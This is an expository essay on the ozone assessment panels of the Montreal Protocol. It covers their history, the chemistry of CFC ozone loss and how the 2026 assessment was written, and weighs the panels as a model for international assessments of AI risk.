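# The ozone assessment panels as a model for assessing AI risk

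## What the ozone panels are and why they come up in debates about AI

The ozone assessment panels are three groups of experts who advise the member governments of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limits the production and consumption of ozone-depleting substances. These governments, called the Parties, make decisions at an annual Meeting of the Parties. The Scientific Assessment Panel (SAP) studies the ozone layer and the atmosphere. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel (EEAP) studies how ozone loss and ultraviolet radiation affect people and ecosystems, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) deals with substitutes, costs, exemptions and funding needs. Each panel writes a full report, the quadrennial assessment, every four years and does specific tasks for the Parties in between.

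The panels come up in debates about artificial intelligence because governments need a model for the international expert assessments of AI they have begun to set up. The usual candidate is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments. Its reports survey a whole field, and government delegates and the report's authors agree on every sentence of a summary. Two international assessments of AI already exist. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, an expert report on general-purpose AI that began after the 2023 Bletchley summit. The UN General Assembly created the other, the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in 2025.

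### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule. About 90% of it is in the stratosphere, which begins 10 to 15 kilometres above the ground. If all the ozone in the atmosphere were spread evenly over the Earth's surface, the layer would be about three millimetres thick. Yet it absorbs most of the Sun's UV-B radiation, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and harms crops and aquatic life. These figures come from *Twenty Questions and Answers About the Ozone Layer* (2022), the Scientific Assessment Panel's (SAP) guide for general readers, hosted by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration.

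Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Manufacturers liked them for refrigerators, spray cans and foams partly because they react with almost nothing. For the same reason, they do not break down in the lower atmosphere, and rain does not wash them out. They accumulate and slowly rise on air movements to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light converts them into more reactive gases. The chlorine then destroys ozone in a catalytic reaction, which does not use up the chlorine, as LibreTexts' *Stratospheric Ozone and Ozone Depletion* explains. One atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules, according to SciTechDaily. Over Antarctica, reactions on the surfaces of very cold clouds greatly increase the most important reactive form of chlorine, so the loss there each spring is severe enough to be called a hole.

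Two quantities from this chemistry matter for the treaty. The first is a gas's atmospheric lifetime, which is 52 years for CFC-11 and 102 for CFC-12, so controls take decades to show their full effect. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), projects that under current policies ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic and by 2040 over most of the world. The second is ozone depletion potential (ODP), the amount of ozone that a kilogram of a substance destroys relative to a kilogram of CFC-11. NOAA puts the ODP of halon-1301, a fire-extinguishing agent, at 17. The ODP of HCFC-22, a refrigerant whose use grew as CFCs were phased out, is 0.038, and that of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a later generation of substitutes, is zero. The treaty weights tonnages by ODP when it sets limits,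 so its legal limits depend on numbers that scientists calculate with atmospheric models.

### The Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol

Governments adopted the parent treaty, the Vienna Convention, in March 1985 without setting limits on any substance. The *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (Centre for International Law, 1985) commits the Parties to cooperate in research, observation and the exchange of information, and to control activities "should it be found" that these damage the ozone layer with adverse effects. Governments therefore accepted a duty to act that depended on a scientific finding before they had agreed what action to take.

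The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed on 16 September 1987 and every country has since joined, limits each Party's production and consumption of ozone-depleting substances. It defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so compliance depends on accounting at factories and borders. As amended, it has held industrialised countries' consumption of the main CFCs at zero since 1996, except for uses that the Parties agree are essential, and it gives developing countries a longer timetable.

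The Parties depend on experts because an assumption that looks reasonable when negotiators write it into a treaty can need checking decades later. For example, the definition of production leaves out chemicals that factories use up as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) traces this exemption to an assumption that emissions from feedstocks come to only 0.5% of the amount produced. As its title indicates, the paper concludes that industrial emissions are now delaying recovery.

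### How an assessment becomes law

Article 6 of the Protocol provides for the checking. Under the text in the Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), the Parties must assess their control measures "beginning in 1990, and at least every four years thereafter", using the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. At least a year before each review they must convene panels of qualified experts and settle the panels' composition and terms of reference. The panels report their conclusions to the Parties, through the treaty's secretariat, within a year of being convened. (The SAP in practice takes about two years over an assessment.)

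Under Article 6, the experts report on the state of knowledge, and the governments that are Parties then assess whether the controls are adequate. This gives the panels a narrow brief, since everything they write bears on one set of controls, and a fixed date, whether or not ozone is in the news.

How the Parties can act on a report depends on whether they need an adjustment or an amendment. An adjustment changes the treatment of substances already on the treaty's lists. The treaty allows the Parties to make adjustments "based on the assessments made pursuant to Article 6". They may revise a substance's ozone-depleting potential or global warming potential, or they may cut production and consumption further and set the amount and date. A proposal must circulate six months before the meeting. The Parties try for consensus, and if that fails they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds majority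 that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The adjustment binds every Party, including those that voted against it, without ratification by national parliaments, and normally takes effect six months after formal notification.

The Parties must amend the Protocol to control a new substance. They can adopt an amendment by a two-thirds vote, but under the Vienna Convention it binds only the governments that ratify it. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added HFCs, which do not deplete ozone but are strong greenhouse gases. Years after its adoption, WMO counted 164 ratifications, well short of the Protocol's universal membership.

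The Parties used the quicker procedure, adjustment, at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018, and amended the treaty five times between 1990 and 2016. According to the treaty text, the adjustments of 1990 to 2007 were based on Article 6 assessments. The panels have no power to legislate, because the Parties "may" act on a report but are not required to. But when a panel finds that a listed chemical is doing more damage than expected, governments can respond with a binding obligation within about a year of someone proposing it.

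### The division of labour among the panels

According to *Assessment Panels*, an archived account of the system, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) began the process in 1988 with four panels, and the Parties to the Montreal Protocol approved them at their first meeting in 1989. The technical and economic panels merged into the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) after the second meeting, in 1990.

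UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VI* contains the panels' original instructions. The science panel was to write four chapters of 50 to 100 pages each, with a ten-page executive summary that policymakers could understand and use. Its leading scientists chose the other experts. All four panels reviewed knowledge, and governments left the wording of the science to the scientists. A separate working group of the Parties had the job of consolidating the panels' reports and drafting recommendations.

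Today four co-chairs lead the SAP, and the Parties endorse their appointment. The co-chairs plan each report and its authorship with advice from an international steering group, according to an earlier joint synthesis by the Montreal Protocol's Assessment Panels. The executive summary is settled at a panel review meeting that lasts about a week. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) reports that hundreds of scientists contribute to or review the 2026 assessment. The SAP can also raise issues without being asked, and WMO's *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting* (2026) notes that the co-chairs bring emerging scientific issues to the Parties' meetings.

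The TEAP works under more detailed rules, which the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer* sets out. Governments nominate its 18 to 22 members, and the Meeting of the Parties appoints them for terms of up to four years. Five technical options committees of about 20 people each work under the panel on subjects such as refrigeration and fire suppression, and the TEAP can form a temporary task force for a single question. Members serve unpaid and in a personal capacity, and none may be a current representative of a Party. They work towards consensus, and their reports must reflect minority views. Observers may not attend meetings. The panel forwards its committees' reports with only agreed editorial and factual corrections, and it can attach its own comments.

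The TEAP "does not evaluate policy issues and does not recommend policy", and it may not judge the merits of a country's plans or regulations. Under the same rule, it may make technical recommendations when the Parties ask for them. Technical advice is hard to keep separate from policy, because judging that no substitute exists for some use comes close to judging that the use should continue.

### The environmental effects panel

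The EEAP assesses the evidence that ozone loss is harmful, which chemists can't establish just by showing that a refrigerant destroys ozone. Its 1989 instructions called for chapters on solar radiation, human health, land plants, aquatic ecosystems, ground-level air quality and damage to materials. Each chapter was to be 5 to 25 pages long and include a list of research needs.

The subject has since widened. A more recent EEAP presentation in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's list of plenary papers covers how ozone loss and ultraviolet radiation interact with climate change. When the three panels previewed their 2022 reports to the Parties, IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations, highlighted connections to food security, plastic pollution and the health of ecosystems, all of which are closer to the EEAP's field than to the other panels'. The Parties have some influence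 over what the reports cover because they adopt a decision on possible areas of focus for all three before the work begins.

The EEAP is small. UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *EEAP Members* lists two co-chairs and 32 members, compared with 25 members in the earlier joint synthesis. Nearly all work at universities or research institutes, three work at consultancies or an instrument company, and each has a public declaration of interests. Twelve of the 34 are in the United States and only six are in developing countries (two in China and one each in Chile, India, Mexico and South Africa), whereas the TEAP's rules aim for about half. Judging by this list, the panel is still far from the widest possible geographical balance that the 1989 instructions asked for.

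The Parties control the panel mainly through its leadership. In the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXI/12*, they endorsed Krishna Pandey of India and Paul Barnes of the United States as new co-chairs for four years, and they gave Barnes a second term in a later decision. The panel works on the same schedule as the other panels. A Lancaster University scientist who became a co-chair in 2010 describes the job as leading the reports produced every four years and presenting current findings to the Parties at their annual meetings.

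The EEAP has less direct influence on the law than its sister panels. The Parties can adjust a substance's ODP or warming potential, which atmospheric scientists estimate, or the size and timing of a cut, which depends largely on whether substitutes exist. The adjustable terms include no figure for skin cancers or crop losses. The EEAP's findings help show how much harm a delay would do, and so how strict the Parties have reason to be. There is still a good case for keeping this work in a separate body, because it separates the people who estimate the harm from those who judge what industry can afford.

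### What an AI assessment might copy

Some complaints about the IPCC explain the appeal of this arrangement. In *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, an article from GESDA, a Geneva foundation for science diplomacy, the political scientist Peter Haas calls the IPCC "slow and cumbersome by design" and attributes this to a feeling in the United States that Montreal had gone too fast. Matthew Paterson of the University of Manchester wants it to answer specific questions from policymakers about which policies work, instead of surveying everything. The ozone panels already take specific questions from the Parties. Short, specific answers are attractive for AI because the systems under study may change during drafting.

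Experts in the same article agree that it would be simplistic to apply the Montreal approach to problems as complex as climate change. Ozone loss had a well-understood cause, CFCs came from a few producers (DuPont alone made a quarter of the world's supply), and substitutes were close at hand. This argument concerns the treaty as a whole, and its way of organising expert advice might be easier to apply elsewhere. But the advice may have worked only because the treaty already had an adjustment procedure that could be used to act on it.

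The published case for copying the panels in AI is thin. A 2023 paper names the SAP as a model, but a fuller argument has to start from how the institutions behave. Each assessment occupies hundreds of scientists for about two years, so if the ozone system is lean, that is because of its mandate, the scope of its questions and the way its reports are approved. The argument would then have to establish which of those features save time or effort, and which an AI assessment could adopt without the support of a treaty like the Montreal Protocol.

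## The first assessments and the decision to phase out CFCs, 1985 to 1990

Governments adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985, and in June 1990 they agreed in London to stop producing CFCs. Scientists completed three large international assessments between those dates, and the ozone panels owe much of their reputation to the belief that these reports persuaded governments to act. The order of events supports only part of that belief.

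### Competing reports and the joint assessment of 1985

By the early 1980s governments had several accounts of the threat to choose from. WMO issued a first scientific statement in 1975. Cox, Wofsy and colleagues write in *Introduction and Science Summary*, the opening chapter of the 1985 assessment, that the US National Academy of Sciences published a report every two years and the UK's Department of the Environment published its own. Small groups of scientists wrote summaries for UNEP and the European Commission, each at a one-week meeting. More than 100 scientists took part in a fuller international report in 1981. Ravishankara, Newman and colleagues recall its estimate that up to about 15% of the ozone column (all the ozone above a point on the ground) would be lost by the middle of the 21st century if CFC emissions were not reduced.

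In 1984 NASA began coordinating a single assessment with six other sponsors, among them WMO, UNEP and the European Commission. About 150 scientists contributed from 11 countries, of which Brazil was the only developing one. They drafted the chapters at more than 30 small meetings between November 1984 and May 1985, and 32 people reviewed the drafts at Les Diablerets in Switzerland that July. The result, WMO's *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* (1985), filled three volumes and about 1,100 pages.

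Its predictions varied a good deal with the model and the assumptions. With releases of the two main CFCs held at the 1980 rate, one-dimensional models, which treat the atmosphere as a single vertical column, gave an eventual ozone loss of 5 to 8%. Two-dimensional models, which add latitude, gave a global average of about 9%, with 4% in the tropics and 14% near the poles. Cox and colleagues report a calculation that varied all the uncertain chemical rates together and gave a loss of 5.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Growth in emissions mattered even more. With CFC releases growing by 1.5% a year or less, and other gases also rising, the models gave a loss of under 3% over 70 years. With growth of 3% a year, they gave a loss of 10%, which was still accelerating.

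The measurements were no more decisive, since the worldwide network of ground instruments showed little sign of a significant trend in total ozone between 1970 and 1983. The case for controls in 1985 therefore rested on a forecast of ozone loss, and the size of the predicted loss depended on the assumed growth rate of the CFC market.

### The ozone hole and the 1987 treaty

Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported in 1985 that ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply each spring. The assessment was then nearly finished. Its summary gives the finding two sentences, the second of which notes that the matter is "presently the subject of further analysis". (GESDA places the first observation of the hole two months after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which is about two years too late.)

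None of the models in the assessment had predicted the hole. They included reactions between gases but not reactions on polar clouds. Scientists had three competing explanations for the hole: chlorine and bromine from industrial chemicals, nitrogen compounds produced during peaks of solar activity, and a change in air circulation.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987 without knowing which explanation was right. Research aircraft were still collecting the evidence, including on nine flights between 28 August and 22 September that measured a bromine compound at high southern latitudes (NOAA, *Contributors and Reviewers*, appendices to the 1989 assessment). The treaty required industrialised countries to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80% of that level from 1993 and 50% from 1998. It also froze consumption of three halons. Developing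 countries had ten more years to comply.

The treaty's scientific basis was therefore the older forecast. WMO's *Scientific Assessment of Stratospheric Ozone* (1989) states that the Protocol rested on "the theoretical prediction" that continued growth in CFCs and halons would eventually cause substantial ozone loss. Negotiators settled on a 50% cut as a compromise between the United States, which wanted deeper cuts, and the European Community, which had preferred a cap on production. The 1985 model results did not identify 50% as the right amount.

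### The Ozone Trends Panel

A second alarming report had appeared in 1985, using satellite data to argue that ozone was declining by about 1% a year over the whole globe. In October 1986 NASA and four partner agencies formed the Ozone Trends Panel to check this claim and the Antarctic one. Watson, Albritton and colleagues explain in *Introduction*, the first chapter of the panel's 1988 report, that more than 100 scientists took part and reanalysed nearly all the ground and satellite data instead of reviewing published papers.

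The panel rejected the satellite claim. A plate that scattered sunlight into the instruments had degraded in orbit, and the earlier analysts had assumed the wrong rate of degradation. After the panel corrected the satellite record using measurements from ground stations, the total ozone decline between 1978 and 1985 was 2 or 3%, and some of that was due to the solar cycle.

The longer ground record showed a smaller but more certain decline. After the panel allowed for known natural variation, ozone between 30 and 64 degrees north had fallen by 1.7 to 3.0% from 1969 to 1986. The winter decline was 2.3 to 6.2%, while most models had predicted 0.8 to 2.0%. Watson and colleagues say that trace gases, chiefly CFCs, "may" account for all or part of the decline. They are more definite about Antarctica, where spring ozone had dropped by more than half and the weight of evidence pointed strongly to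 man-made chlorine as the main cause.

This changed the argument for controls, because ozone loss had already happened over the latitudes where most people in the treaty's richer member countries live, and the models had underestimated it. Rejecting the satellite result probably helped the panel's credibility, since that result had favoured regulation.

### The first treaty panel

Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol required a review of its controls in 1990. UNEP held a planning meeting in The Hague in October 1988 with about 70 scientists, and a steering committee fixed the chapters, authors and timetable in London that November. Authors wrote the science report between January and June 1989. From 10 to 14 July, 43 scientists from 14 countries reviewed it, again at Les Diablerets, and a working group of governments met in Nairobi at the end of August to consider it with the other three panels'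 reports. The whole process took under a year, less than half the time the SAP now spends on an assessment. This was easier because the report was partly an update and could build on those of 1985 and 1988.

Robert Watson of NASA and Daniel Albritton of NOAA chaired the panel. Scientists from 25 countries took part as authors, contributors or reviewers, and some worked for CFC producers. NOAA lists a DuPont scientist among the contributors to the chapters on model predictions and ozone depletion potentials. It also lists two scientists from the chemical company Allied-Signal for the chapter on trends. Fifteen producers had paid for a study of CFC substitutes by more than 50 scientists, and the panel used this study and published it as a second volume.

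By 1989 the evidence had ruled out the solar and circulation theories of the hole. The panel also found the same chlorine chemistry over the Arctic, although it could not yet identify a clear ozone loss there. It admitted that its models could not simulate polar clouds properly. This was a serious problem for a report on how far to cut emissions, because the models would probably understate the benefit of any cut. To get around this, the panel used two simpler quantities, ozone depletion potential and the total amount of chlorine in the air.

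### Weighting a basket of gases

WMO calculated the ozone depletion potential (ODP) of a gas x from two model results:

ODP(x) = (ozone loss per kilogram of x emitted) ÷ (ozone loss per kilogram of CFC-11 emitted)

Both losses are steady-state values, calculated by keeping emissions constant until the modelled atmosphere stops changing. The table multiplies the tonnages of five gases by their ODPs. The tonnages are the panel's estimates for 1985, and the ODPs are from within its range of results. For halon-1301, the table shows the results of both models that the panel used.

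| Gas | Amount in 1985 (thousand tonnes) | ODP | Weighted amount (thousand tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | 350 | 1.0 | 350 |
| CFC-12 | 450 | 0.9 | 405 |
| CFC-113 | 150 | 0.8 | 120 |
| HCFC-22 | 140 | 0.05 | 7 |
| Halon-1301 | 8 | 7.8 to 13.2 | 62 to 106 |
| Total | 1,098 | | 944 to 988 |

Weighting cuts HCFC-22's share of this basket from 13% by mass to less than 1%, and raises halon-1301's share from under 1% to between 7% and 11%. The basket is only an illustration, because the 1987 treaty set separate weighted limits for CFCs and halons and none for HCFC-22. Within the CFC group, though, the weighting let a country choose which gases to give up first and so meet its limit at lower cost.

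A chemical's ODP depends on the period over which its damage is counted. HCFC-22 breaks down much faster than CFC-11, so it does more of its damage early. WMO calculated that in the first decades after emissions begin, its effect can reach about 0.2 times that of CFC-11, which would make its entry in the table 28 instead of 7. A government worried about the next 30 years therefore had reason to be warier of HCFC-22 than the official ODP implied.

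### Why halving emissions would not have been enough

CFCs stay in the air so long that their concentration can keep rising even after emissions are cut. In 1985, for example, the concentration of CFC-12 was 375 parts per trillion, or about 8 million tonnes in the whole atmosphere. The panel used a lifetime of 120 years, which means that natural processes removed roughly 67,000 tonnes a year, while industry added 450,000. Halving emissions would have left 225,000 tonnes a year, still more than three times the removal rate, so the concentration would have kept rising. Holding it steady would have taken an immediate cut of about 85%.

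The panel did this kind of accounting for all the chlorine-bearing gases together. It multiplied the number of chlorine atoms in each gas by the gas's concentration and added the results to get a total it called chlorine loading. The table gives WMO's projections in parts per billion. In the rows for 50% and 95% cuts, HCFC-22 replaces half of the CFCs removed.

| Emissions from 2000 | 1985 | 2000 | 2030 | 2060 | 2090 |
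|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs frozen at 1985 level | 2.98 | 4.52 | 7.09 | 9.16 | 10.72 |
| CFCs cut by 50% | 2.98 | 4.41 | 5.93 | 7.15 | 8.09 |
| CFCs cut by 95% | 2.98 | 4.31 | 4.89 | 5.35 | 5.73 |
| As above, with carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform held at 1985 concentrations | 2.98 | 4.07 | 4.17 | 4.15 | 4.05 |
| CFCs, HCFC-22, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform all ended | 2.98 | 4.21 | 2.58 | 1.95 | 1.55 |

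Even if every country had cut CFCs by half, roughly what the treaty required, chlorine in the air would have more than doubled by 2060. A 95% cut would not have stopped the rise, because carbon tetrachloride and the solvent methyl chloroform were outside the treaty and still increasing. Together they add 1.2 parts per billion by 2060, the difference between the third and fourth rows.

The hole had appeared when chlorine was at 1.5 to 2 parts per billion, so the panel could compare chlorine under each policy with that level instead of relying on ozone models it knew were incomplete. Only the policy in the last row brings chlorine below 2 parts per billion by 2060. The panel's main policy conclusion was that a complete phase-out of CFCs, halons, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, along with careful thought about HCFCs, was "one of a limited number of approaches" that would bring Antarctic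 ozone back close to its natural state. Because this wording was conditional, governments could still reject the goal, but they had little room to claim that the existing cuts would achieve it.

Later assessments replaced chlorine loading with equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC). Newman, Daniel and colleagues (2007), in *A new formulation of equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC)*, trace the measure to a paper of 1995, so the negotiators in London did not have it. The formula is:

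EESC(t) = a × [ Σ(chlorine gases) n·f·ρ + α × Σ(bromine gases) n·f·ρ ]

Here n is the number of chlorine or bromine atoms in a molecule of the gas, ρ is the gas's concentration in the stratosphere at time t, and f is the fraction of the gas that has broken down there and released its atoms. The factor α allows for bromine's greater power to destroy ozone, and Newman and colleagues set it at 60. The factor a only scales the total, and they set it at 1. Since air takes years to rise from the ground, ρ is estimated from earlier surface measurements, taken about three years before for the stratosphere at middle latitudes and five and a half years before for the stratosphere near the poles.

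With their values for middle latitudes and the surface concentrations of 2000, CFC-11 contributes 3 × 0.47 × 262.6, or about 370 parts per trillion. The fire-extinguishing gas halon-1211 contributes 60 × 1 × 0.62 × 4.0, or about 149 parts per trillion. Halon-1211 was about 65 times less abundant than CFC-11 but contributed 40% as much. Chlorine loading does not include this contribution because it leaves out bromine, which the 1989 panel had to track separately.

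The 1987 cuts look no better if we apply the newer formula to the panel's figures. Under the 50% cut, bromine rises from 13 parts per trillion in 1985 to 22 in 2060. If every gas released all its atoms, as most nearly do in the oldest polar air, EESC would rise from 3,760 parts per trillion (2,980 + 60 × 13) to 8,470 (7,150 + 60 × 22). HCFC-22 releases less than half of its chlorine even there, but EESC still about doubles after correcting for that. NOAA's *Twenty Questions* (2022) plots EESC to the end of the century for each version of the treaty, and the curve for the 1987 controls alone keeps rising.

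### What governments agreed in London

At their second meeting, in June 1990, the Parties agreed that industrialised countries would halve production and consumption of CFCs by 1995 and end both by 2000. These countries would also phase out halons by 2000, except for essential uses. An amendment added carbon tetrachloride, to be phased out by 2000, and methyl chloroform, by 2005. The Parties also set up a fund, paid for by richer countries, to help developing countries stop using these chemicals.

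The list of chemicals closely matches the science panel's, except for HCFCs, which the Parties treated as transitional substitutes and did not yet limit. In one of the panel's scenarios, emissions of CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform end by 2000, but HCFC-22 grows and permanently replaces half of the CFCs. Chlorine is still at 3.3 parts per billion in 2060, well above the level at which the hole appeared. On these numbers, the London agreement would have stopped the rise in chlorine but not repaired the Antarctic ozone layer. The Parties began to control HCFCs two years later.

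### Did the assessments cause the phase-out?

One WMO publication states that the assessments "provided the basis" for the negotiations of 1985 and 1987. WMO's *Executive Summary* (1998) describes the later assessments more modestly, as input to the treaty's amendments and adjustments. A NOAA chronology lists the reports alongside the treaty steps. WMO and NOAA produced the assessments themselves, and the order of events does not show that the reports caused the decisions.

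Governments made two important decisions before the relevant scientific assessments had been reviewed. They adopted the Vienna Convention four months before reviewers met to discuss the 1985 assessment, so any scientific basis for the convention must have come from earlier work. In May 1989, at the first meeting of the parties to the Montreal Protocol, in Helsinki, governments declared that they would phase out CFCs no later than 2000. The protocol's science panel did not hold its review until July, so its report cannot have produced the decision in principle to end CFCs. The report could have influenced which other chemicals the 1990 London agreement covered, and it helped turn the declaration into binding law.

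Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, gives assessments a large role in his history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003). In his account, the 1985 report mattered because it replaced competing assessments with a single authoritative one. When there were several reports, each side could rely on the one that suited it. Once the leading scientists from the main producing countries had signed the same document, a delegation could no longer plausibly deny that continued growth in CFCs was dangerous. Parson gives as much weight to the technology panels that began in 1989. Engineers from the industries that used CFCs compared what each could do without, and their reports showed that much deeper cuts were feasible than governments had assumed. This made it easier for the Parties to tighten the controls repeatedly.

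This account explains why agreement on the science came in the mid-1980s, when the predicted losses were no larger than before. It explains the size of the first cuts less well, since the United States and the European Community had the same assessment in 1987 but wanted very different limits. It also depends on companies telling a panel what they could do without, which they had less reason to do before they expected a phase-out.

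Peter Haas emphasizes the people involved. He calls a group like the ozone scientists an epistemic community, meaning experts who agree on the science and also share values and policy goals. GESDA reports that he contrasts such groups with government-appointed experts, who he thinks tend to give policymakers the advice they want. The history of the ozone assessments gives his view some support. Watson and Albritton worked on all three assessments. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, who first proposed in 1974 that CFCs destroy ozone, each took part in at least two. People who had worked on the evidence together for years could produce a report in months and explain it to their own governments.

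However, many of these experts worked for government agencies, mainly NASA and NOAA, so Haas's distinction between a community and appointed experts is unclear here. The author lists also include scientists from companies that sold CFCs, so it is doubtful that everyone shared a policy goal, but agreeing on the data was enough for them to write the reports. The community's influence is also hard to separate from that of the evidence, because the ozone hole would have alarmed governments whoever described it.

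The main rival explanation is that countries and CFC producers stood to gain economically from the treaty. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the United States acted because it estimated that the benefits of controls, mostly avoided skin cancers, would far exceed the costs even if it acted alone. The economist Scott Barrett makes a similar calculation in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) but also credits the treaty's design. Restrictions on trade with non-members made it expensive to stay out, and the fund paid developing countries to join. Adil Najam of Boston University, quoted by GESDA, says that firms in the United States and Europe faced growing competition in CFCs from Mexico, India, China and others, and were better placed than these rivals to sell substitutes.

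Costs and interests explain much that the assessments do not, including why developing countries joined and why industry gave way so quickly compared with fossil fuel producers later. But the benefit side of Sunstein's calculation depends on science, because nobody can count avoided skin cancers without an estimate of how much ozone will disappear. That estimate came from the same models and scientists as the assessments. Interests also explain the timing poorly, since producers had a commercial reason to prefer substitutes for some years before they accepted a phase-out.

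DuPont is the best test of the two views. The company had resisted regulation but in 1986 accepted some international limit on growth. In early March 1988 its chairman told US senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic reductions. The Ozone Trends Panel announced its findings on 15 March, and on 24 March DuPont said it would stop making CFCs. The cost of substitutes cannot have changed much in three weeks, so the panel's findings are the most likely reason for the timing. But they were probably not enough on their own. The treaty had already created a prospective market for substitutes, and a firm with none in development would have been more inclined to dispute the same findings. DuPont also had direct access to the evidence through Mack McFarland, a member of the Trends Panel whom NOAA lists as a DuPont scientist in the 1989 assessment.

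## How the 2026 ozone assessment was written

The first treaty assessment took less than a year. Governments began the 2026 assessment with a decision in October 2023 and will not formally consider the result until 2027. By early November 2026 the Scientific Assessment Panel (SAP) had published the Executive Summary but not the core report, which NOAA expected at the end of the year.

### What governments asked for

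The Parties commissioned all three panels' 2026 reports at their 35th meeting, in Nairobi. SilverLining's *Updates from 35th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol (MOP35)* (2023) reproduces the decision. (SilverLining is an American non-profit that promotes research on reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, so its commentary on the meeting comes from an interested party.)

The decision lists ten topics for the SAP and sets a deadline of 31 December 2026. Several topics continue earlier work, such as tracking the state of the ozone layer, the Antarctic hole, losses over the Arctic and trends in the controlled gases. The Parties also asked the panel to compare emissions estimated from measurements of the air with those estimated from the production and use that countries report. Where the two disagree, as they do for the refrigerant by-product HFC-23, the panel was to look for unknown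 sources. For any further measures to protect ozone, it was to calculate the benefit in total ozone, in equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC) and in avoided greenhouse gas emissions.

These instructions list the topics to assess without prescribing the findings. The panel also has some freedom to choose topics, because the last of the ten is any other issue relevant to the two ozone treaties. In a separate paragraph, the Parties ask all three panels to tell them about significant developments. Governments would therefore find it hard to keep a subject out of the assessment, though they can easily add one.

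They do argue about what to add. At a working group meeting in 2026, Lesotho proposed asking the SAP and the technology panel for more information on nitrous oxide, which it described as the last ozone-depleting substance outside the Protocol's controls. Lesotho withdrew the proposal immediately after presenting it, but the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports a heated debate in which some delegates held that the gas was outside the treaty's scope. Nitrous oxide was already on the SAP's list from 2023, among the substances that might be of concern, so these delegates probably objected less to scientists studying the gas than to a special request that could look like a first step towards controlling it.

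### How the remit has grown

Much of the 2023 list concerns climate, largely because the Kigali Amendment brought HFCs under the treaty. The SAP now tracks these gases in the atmosphere and estimates how much warming the Protocol prevents. Its 2022 assessment estimated that the HFC controls would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. The MyJoyOnline headline *Ozone layer recovery on track to prevent a 0.5C increase* wrongly credits this to the recovery of the ozone layer. The Ozone Secretariat gives a higher figure of up to one degree, which includes the warming avoided through more efficient cooling equipment.

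Some substitutes for HFCs break down into trifluoroacetic acid, a very persistent chemical that collects in water. The 2023 decision also asks both the SAP and the Environmental Effects Assessment Panel (EEAP) to cover this chemical. At the 2026 working group meeting, the technology panel's representative referred questions about it to those two panels, according to the Ozone Secretariat's record.

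Stratospheric aerosol injection is further from the original remit. It is a proposal to cool the planet by releasing reflective particles, or gases that form them, into the stratosphere. The particles would give chlorine more surfaces to react on, as polar clouds do over Antarctica, which could delay ozone recovery. The 2022 assessment devoted a chapter to it. MyJoyOnline reports that the panel was examining geoengineering for the first time, but the 2018 assessment had discussed it briefly.

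In 2023 the Parties kept the subject on the SAP's list and, in a separate decision led by Australia, asked the panel to continue reporting important developments, including new scenarios and modelling. They also asked the EEAP to consider how such schemes would affect human health and ecosystems. According to SilverLining, the subject is still a small part of the Parties' work, and delegates from developing countries have little capacity to engage with it.

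This growth weakens the connection between the panel's findings and the treaty's controls. The Parties can tighten the limit on a controlled gas by adjustment, but they have no such procedure for aerosol injection, or for the rockets, satellites, supersonic aircraft, wildfires and volcanic eruptions in the same item of the list. On these subjects the SAP is a general scientific adviser, more like the IPCC than its reputation suggests.

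### Two years of drafting and review

The table follows NOAA's timetable for the science report, with the Parties' decisions added. The dates are the planned ones.

| Date | Step | Who does the work | Part of governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Areas of focus | The Parties | Adopt the decision |
| 2024 | Discussion paper; choice of lead authors and review editor | Co-chairs and other scientists | None listed |
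| January to May 2025 | Chapter teams; rough drafts | Authors and steering committee | None listed |
| May to December 2025 | First full drafts; first external review | Authors, steering committee and outside reviewers | None listed |
| January to June 2026 | Second full drafts; second external review | Authors, steering committee and outside reviewers | None listed |
| 20 to 24 July 2026 | Review of the Executive Summary in Geneva | Authors and panel | None listed |
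| September 2026 | Executive Summary goes to the secretariat | Panel | Receive it |
| 31 December 2026 | Core report goes to the secretariat | Panel | Receive it |
| 2027 | Consideration of the reports | Working group and Meeting of the Parties | Discuss them and decide whether to act |

The 2024 discussion paper went to the scientific community for comment. Governments heard about the plans separately. A UNEP Ozone Secretariat list of plenary papers includes an SAP presentation on the 2026 assessment, and the other papers listed suggest the meeting was in 2024.

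Rough drafts were due on 7 April 2025. Nine days later the lead authors met the steering committee in York for two days, and they had until 7 May to revise. Full drafts followed at the end of July. The steering committee reviewed these over three weeks in August, and outside reviewers had a month from mid-September. In November and December the authors met to deal with the comments, with the review editor involved. They then wrote a second full draft, which went through the same two kinds of review, so each chapter was reviewed four times before the Geneva meeting.

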